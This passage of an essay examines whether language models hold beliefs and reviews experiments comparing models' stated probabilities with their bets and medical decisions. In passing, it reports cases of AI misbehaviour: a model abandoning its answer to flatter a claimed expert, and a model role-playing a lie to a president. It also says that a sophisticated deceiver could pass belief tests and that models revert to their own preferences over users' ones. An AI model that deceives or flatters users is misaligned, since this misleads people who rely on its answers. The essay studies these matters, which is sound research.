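Even a state that met all four criteria might not be a belief. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that it could be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, even if she seriously doubts it. What she accepts guides her actions, is fairly consistent, and can concern any subject. It is also usually accurate if most of her clients are innocent.

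Friedman and Duede say that we can tell belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. So researchers might ask a travel assistant about Australia's capital in a pub quiz, then while it is booking an expensive flight, and then after showing it a forged news report. Probing the model's activations on a list of isolated sentences won't reveal whether it believes or merely accepts them.

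They draw a parallel with neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues complained in 2017 that researchers were studying brain circuits without paying enough attention to what animals do. Nobody could discover flight just by examining an ostrich feather. Similarly, researchers had studied how fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields respond to signals covering the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the researchers realised that prey produce much narrower signals. They then tested signals like these and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

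Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start from how models behave in many kinds of conversation, and can largely set aside the question of whether models have mental states. The first recommendation is convincing. Steering experiments already depend on behaviour, because researchers look at what a model writes to find out whether it uses an internal state.

The second half of the argument doesn't follow. Acceptance is a problem for probes applied to isolated sentences, but researchers could also use probes while varying the stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede reply that designing the data for this would be a research project in itself. They are probably right, but that is a reason to do the project. Behaviour also has to be interpreted. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, for example, allows that any particular answer may reflect a belief only noisily.

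The flattery experiment illustrates why we need evidence from both activations and behavior. Ying and colleagues asked a model a science question, then asked it again after a user had claimed relevant expertise and given a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie, on the assumption that it still believed its first answer. But someone who changes their answer after hearing from a mathematician with a PhD may have been persuaded. If the model was persuaded, it wasn't lying, and we shouldn't expect a probe for ordinary falsehoods to detect a lie. We can't tell from the activations alone whether the model lied or was persuaded. It would help to know whether it goes back to its first answer when the user leaves, and which answer it relies on to solve the next problem.

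## Experiments on what language models say and choose

A researcher who can't see inside a model can still ask it about the same thing in several ways. Suppose a model says a patient has a 60% chance of kidney disease, advises against a cheap test for it, and then accepts a bet that the patient is ill. Saying that this model thinks the patient is probably ill would not help us much to predict what it does. If its answers were consistent, the same description could help us predict its next answer. But if we can interpret the answers freely enough, we can make any set of them consistent.

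### One number can encode any behaviour

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a patient at random. We write 1 for each yes and 0 for each no after a decimal point to get a number such as 0.1011001110. We could then call this number the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, and say that the model answers each question by checking the corresponding digit. We could explain any set of answers this way.

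In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a single number can encode any behaviour if we allow any rule for getting from a belief to an action. This is a mathematical version of the triviality objection, because every system would then have beliefs.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a similar trick works with desires. If a model's preferences can vary freely from patient to patient, we can explain any decision by saying that the model wanted to make it about that patient. Wilder, who worked on both papers, argues in a blog post that we therefore need some standard for how a rational agent's beliefs, statements and actions fit together.

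Smolin and Wilder set such a standard by restricting what the number can do. They call it *z*, and it has to account for everything that a model's answers about one patient have in common. A higher *z* must also make the model more likely to act as though the patient is ill. For yes-or-no decisions, they use this formula:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β × ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), where β is greater than 0

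Here *p* is the probability that the model says yes, for example to screening the patient. Both sides of the formula use log-odds, which convert a probability of 50% to 0, higher probabilities to positive numbers and lower ones to negative numbers. The log-odds of saying yes therefore rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the belief. The values of α and β can differ between questions. Together they determine the level of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β determines how sharply its behaviour changes around that level.

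If β is 2 and α is 2.77, a model recommends screening half the time when its *z* is 20%, about 75% of the time when it is 30%, and about 16% of the time when it is 10%. If β is 10 and α is 13.86, the model still recommends screening half the time at 20%, but almost always at 30% and almost never at 10%.

The formula rules out the trick with the digits, because it requires that a higher *z* always make yes more likely. Moving from 0.101 to 0.110 increases the number but changes the third answer from yes to no. The formula also rules out some predictable behaviour. If a model recommended screening only when it put the chance of illness between 20% and 40%, we could predict its decisions perfectly, but it wouldn't be treating illness as a reason to screen.

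Smolin and Wilder also predict answers they didn't use in their estimates. They estimate α and β from one group of cases and keep them fixed. For each new case, they infer *z* from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. This would fail for a model that answered at random, because some of its answers would be no help in predicting the others. The claim that a model acts on a single degree of belief could therefore turn out to be false.

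### The experiment

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the models read short profiles of real patients and judged whether each had chronic kidney disease. In another, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. In the third, they predicted the results of survey experiments, such as whether reading about rising share prices, rather than about a mobile phone network, makes people think blue-collar workers are doing better.

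Each model gave sixteen answers about each case. Three were judgments of how likely something was, including one probability stated as a number. The other thirteen were decisions, most of which came in sets of three that should have the same answer. One set about a patient goes like this:

1. Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%.
2. Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.
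3. Decide whether to screen the patient, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person.

If *q* is the probability of disease, the bet gains 4*q* − (1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking when *q* is above 20%. In the third version, the average loss is 4*q* without screening and 1 − *q* with it, so screening is also better above 20%. In general, a bet at odds of *r* to 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder set *r* to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

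They scored their predictions by taking pairs of cases in which a model had given different answers and checking how often the predictions put the two in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. For the most capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, whether they predicted decisions from likelihood judgments or likelihood judgments from decisions. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

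Smolin and Wilder tried letting the response to *z* follow a flexible curve, and also tried using two numbers for each case instead of one. Neither version predicted the answers noticeably better than the simpler formula.

They then made the test harder by predicting answers to a type of question they had left out when fitting the formula, for example by fitting it to thresholds and costs and then predicting bets. They also fitted it to two domains and tested it on the third. The predictions for the most capable models remained accurate even when both the domain and the type of question were new, but accuracy fell considerably for weaker models. This suggests that an observer has to learn separately how a weak model handles each type of question.

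The weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about screening. This might be something like risk aversion, or they might just respond differently to the word "bet". The strongest models showed little of this effect, and they also switched from no to yes close to the threshold in the instructions.

These findings are relevant to the complaint that ascribing a belief to a model explains nothing. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive accuracy that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. A hospital could ask such a model how likely a patient is to be ill and then predict fairly well what it would recommend under several policies. A weak model's stated probability would be a much less reliable guide.

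### When models don't act on what they say

Yamin and colleagues used a stricter test of stated probabilities in four medical tasks. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one. If the patients it diagnoses have the disease more often than others with the same stated probability, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. The probabilities then don't fully describe the belief that the model acts on.

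The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all sixteen combinations of model and task, they found that the decisions contained some information that the stated probabilities did not. To measure how much, they predicted who was ill from the stated probabilities alone, and then from the probabilities and the decisions together. Adding the decisions reduced the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama, but only about 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

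A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass this test, since neither would contain any information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also checked whether models became more likely to act as though a patient was ill when they stated a higher probability. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations, and clearly didn't in one, where Llama was assessing children with fevers. The other six results were compatible with a weak relationship or none.

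Passing both tests would show only that a model behaves like some roughly rational agent that believes what it says. Yamin and colleagues note that a pass fails to disprove the model's report rather than proving it, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They asked seven models how likely various future events were, then had them bet on the same events at odds from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the odds imply 80%. Nearly all the models could do this for a coin toss. With real events, no model's bets matched its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models were often on the wrong side in most of their bets.

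In another experiment, Pal and colleagues offered the models a search tool and told them its answers were reliable. A sensible model would use it more on questions where it had little confidence in its own answer. Most models did so to some extent, but for Llama and Mistral, some measures of confidence had almost no relation to whether they searched. In a third experiment, a user told the models that their answers were wrong. The models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended answers they were not confident in.

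These results don't contradict Smolin and Wilder as directly as they seem to. Pal and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They also treated each measure of confidence as the belief itself, whereas Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from several answers and allowed for noise in each. Quick answers can also easily differ from considered ones, in people as well as in models. One of Pal and colleagues' measures came from a prompt that told the model to reply only "T" or "F", while Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer.

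The market odds were also new evidence that the models could have learned from. But this can't easily explain why they bet on the wrong side. A model that starts at 60% and moves part of the way towards a market price of 80% should still bet against the event.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and suspect that both are partly right. Their methods may not have measured the confidence that guides the models' actions, or there may be no fixed confidence to measure. The models mostly bet on the same side even when the researchers changed how the models should value money, which favours the first explanation because it suggests that the bets followed something fairly stable. But stronger models weren't always more consistent than weaker ones, which doesn't fit the steady improvement that Smolin and Wilder found.

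A model may also have goals of its own. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another paper by Yamin and colleagues, which reports that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. A loss-averse model might refuse a good bet even if the user has told it to consider only the average result, and so appear not to believe the probability it had stated.

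*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models often stated their uncertainty accurately, but acted as though mistakes carried almost no penalty even when the penalties were severe. Smolin and Wilder's main formula could still fit such a model, because it estimates a separate switching point for each question and doesn't require that point to be sensible. Their harder test should expose the problem, since it predicts decisions from the thresholds that the instructions imply. Showing that a model combines its beliefs with the goals it has been given therefore requires the harder test.

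### Beliefs that break the rules of probability

Another kind of inconsistency concerns how models change their minds. Bayes' theorem gives the correct new probability after someone receives evidence. Suppose a model thinks that 10% of patients have a disease, that a test detects 99% of those who have it, and that the test wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of those who don't. After a positive result, the model should put the chance of disease at

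(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take evidence into account. Some came close to what Bayes' theorem requires, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the models had learned. Surprisingly, models often did better on the tasks with the rules of thumb.

This can happen when a model's assumptions are wrong. Suppose the test detects only 80% of cases and gives a false positive for 20% of healthy people. The correct answer after a positive result is about 31%. A model that answers 40% is inconsistent with its own assumptions, but it is much closer to the truth than one that calculates 92% from them.

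Chen and colleagues studied whether models arrive at their beliefs correctly, and Smolin and Wilder studied whether models act on the beliefs they have. Both sets of findings can be right, because a model could arrive at a probability of 40% incorrectly and still act on that figure in everything it does next. Yamin and colleagues found signs that the two abilities are separate. They checked whether a model's probability for a whole group matched the average of its probabilities for the group's parts, as it should. Models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this test.

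Smolin and Wilder point out that people's beliefs don't obey the rules of probability either. If belief required perfect consistency, nobody would have beliefs. Fodor asked only that the generalisations of everyday psychology be *largely* true, and everyday psychology still applies to people who misjudge the result of a medical test. The inconsistencies also seem to become less common as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models broke the rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

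### Whether a belief belongs to a model or a conversation

When people say that ChatGPT believes something, they could be ascribing the belief to the trained model, which thousands of people may be using at once, or to an instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation.

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of thirty cases in each domain. They then asked the model for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than other answers about the same case, and differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation.

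Another experiment tested whether answers from one instance could predict those of another that had reasoned about the same case separately. They usually could to some extent, but answers from the same instance were generally better predictors, and sometimes much better ones. Instances therefore share a great deal of background knowledge, but they may reach different conclusions about the same case.

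Whether a belief belongs to the model or only to one instance of it may depend on the belief. We expect nearly every instance of a good model to treat Canberra as the capital of Australia, because the model learned this in training, so it makes sense to say the model believes it. But if one instance decides during a game of Werewolf that a player called Jamie is lying, and another decides that Jamie is honest, the question of what the model believes about Jamie may have no useful answer.

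Comparing answers from separate conversations can also make a model look less coherent than it is. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations often break basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. Inconsistency between conversations may be like inconsistency between two people, which doesn't make either of them irrational.

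### Role-play and deception

Knowing what a model believes is most clearly useful in research on deception, because a model is lying only if it believes that what it says is false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a definition of belief much like Dennett's, based on how well a belief predicts behaviour. They argue that researchers need clear examples of honest and deceptive models to test a lie detector, but that such examples are very hard to find, partly because it is hard to tell what a model believes.

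Their first case comes from a set of prompts designed to measure lying. One casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues told the model that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. It was probably writing a story about an agent who deceives a president, rather than trying to deceive one itself.

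In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. This time they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, although strong evidence against it sometimes worked. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers think the original prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was mistaken rather than lying.

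Their definition seems to give sensible answers in both cases, since "it is playing a part" predicts Gemini's behavior in the first and "it thinks it is Qwen" predicts it in the second. But they had to ask follow-up questions to find this out, and a model keeping up a lie could answer those dishonestly too.

Smith and colleagues identify three reasons the definition is harder to apply to language models than to animals. A model's apparent beliefs change easily with the context. We also know less about what a model wants than about what a dog wants, so we often have to guess its beliefs and desires together. Finally, a chatbot does little except write text. When a person says the ice is safe but refuses to walk on it, we judge their belief by the refusal, but when a chatbot writes two conflicting sentences, neither one obviously reveals its real belief.

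Smolin and Wilder avoid much of this difficulty by asking direct questions with stated payoffs. Even in Werewolf, they prompt the model to analyze the game and don't require it to stay in character, so their results don't show whether a model keeps its beliefs while playing a character who disagrees with them. Researchers could test this by giving a model such a role and checking whether its bets and recommendations follow the character's opinions or its own.

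### Whether a risk score would pass

The poor results for weak models show that a language model doesn't meet Smolin and Wilder's standard automatically. A model can write fluent English about kidney disease and still fail to act on a consistent view of who has it. But if a much simpler device could meet the standard, we might doubt that the standard has much to do with belief.

Suppose a clinic calculates a risk score with a short program. The program adds points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure, converts the total into a probability of kidney disease, and recommends screening if the probability is at least 20%. A programmer then adds rules for the other questions, so that the program accepts a bet paying *r* to 1 whenever the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1). Every decision now depends only on the probability, and a higher probability always favours treating the patient as ill.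 Anyone who knew the probability could predict all thirteen decisions without error. The program would also show no framing effects, unlike several of the language models.

Few people would conclude that the program believes the patient is ill. Wilder says that belief requires behaviour that is predictable and also makes sense as that of a roughly rational agent. This requirement excludes the model that screens only patients between 20% and 40%, but it doesn't exclude the risk score, because the programmer wrote its rules to be rational.

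McCarthy would probably have said that the program has a few very simple beliefs, as he did about thermostats. Bennett would have denied it, because the rule "work out the score and compare it with the threshold" covers everything the program does, so adding a belief gains us nothing. But his argument is also a problem for the experiment, because Smolin and Wilder's formula is itself a score with a threshold, and it predicts the strong models' answers very well. If we looked only at those sixteen answers, we would have little more reason to ascribe a belief to GPT-5.6 Terra than to the clinic's program.

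The difference between GPT-5.6 Terra and the risk score lies in what else each can do. The same model could handle questions about patients, games of Werewolf and surveys without anyone writing a rule for each type of question. The risk score can't do anything with a Werewolf transcript. A programmer could build a separate score for each domain, but would have to add another for every new subject a user might bring up.

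A second difference concerns inference, which Fodor's third condition requires. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will also advise against taking ibuprofen, order a blood test, and reconsider if the result is normal. The risk score does none of this. Language models can write such advice, but Smolin and Wilder didn't test whether it varies with *z* as the models' decisions do. They tested one belief at a time, in problems that required a single decision, and they suggest that future work move beyond such problems. Checking whether a model's bets predict its advice about painkillers would come much closer to testing for F-belief.

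Even that experiment couldn't rule out a machine like Block's, so a representationalist would still want to look inside the model. Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and they concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness has no reason to be persuaded by more accurate predictions, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything. But the claim that models only produce plausible text, with no consistent view behind it, is about behaviour, and it looks wrong for the strongest models in these three domains.
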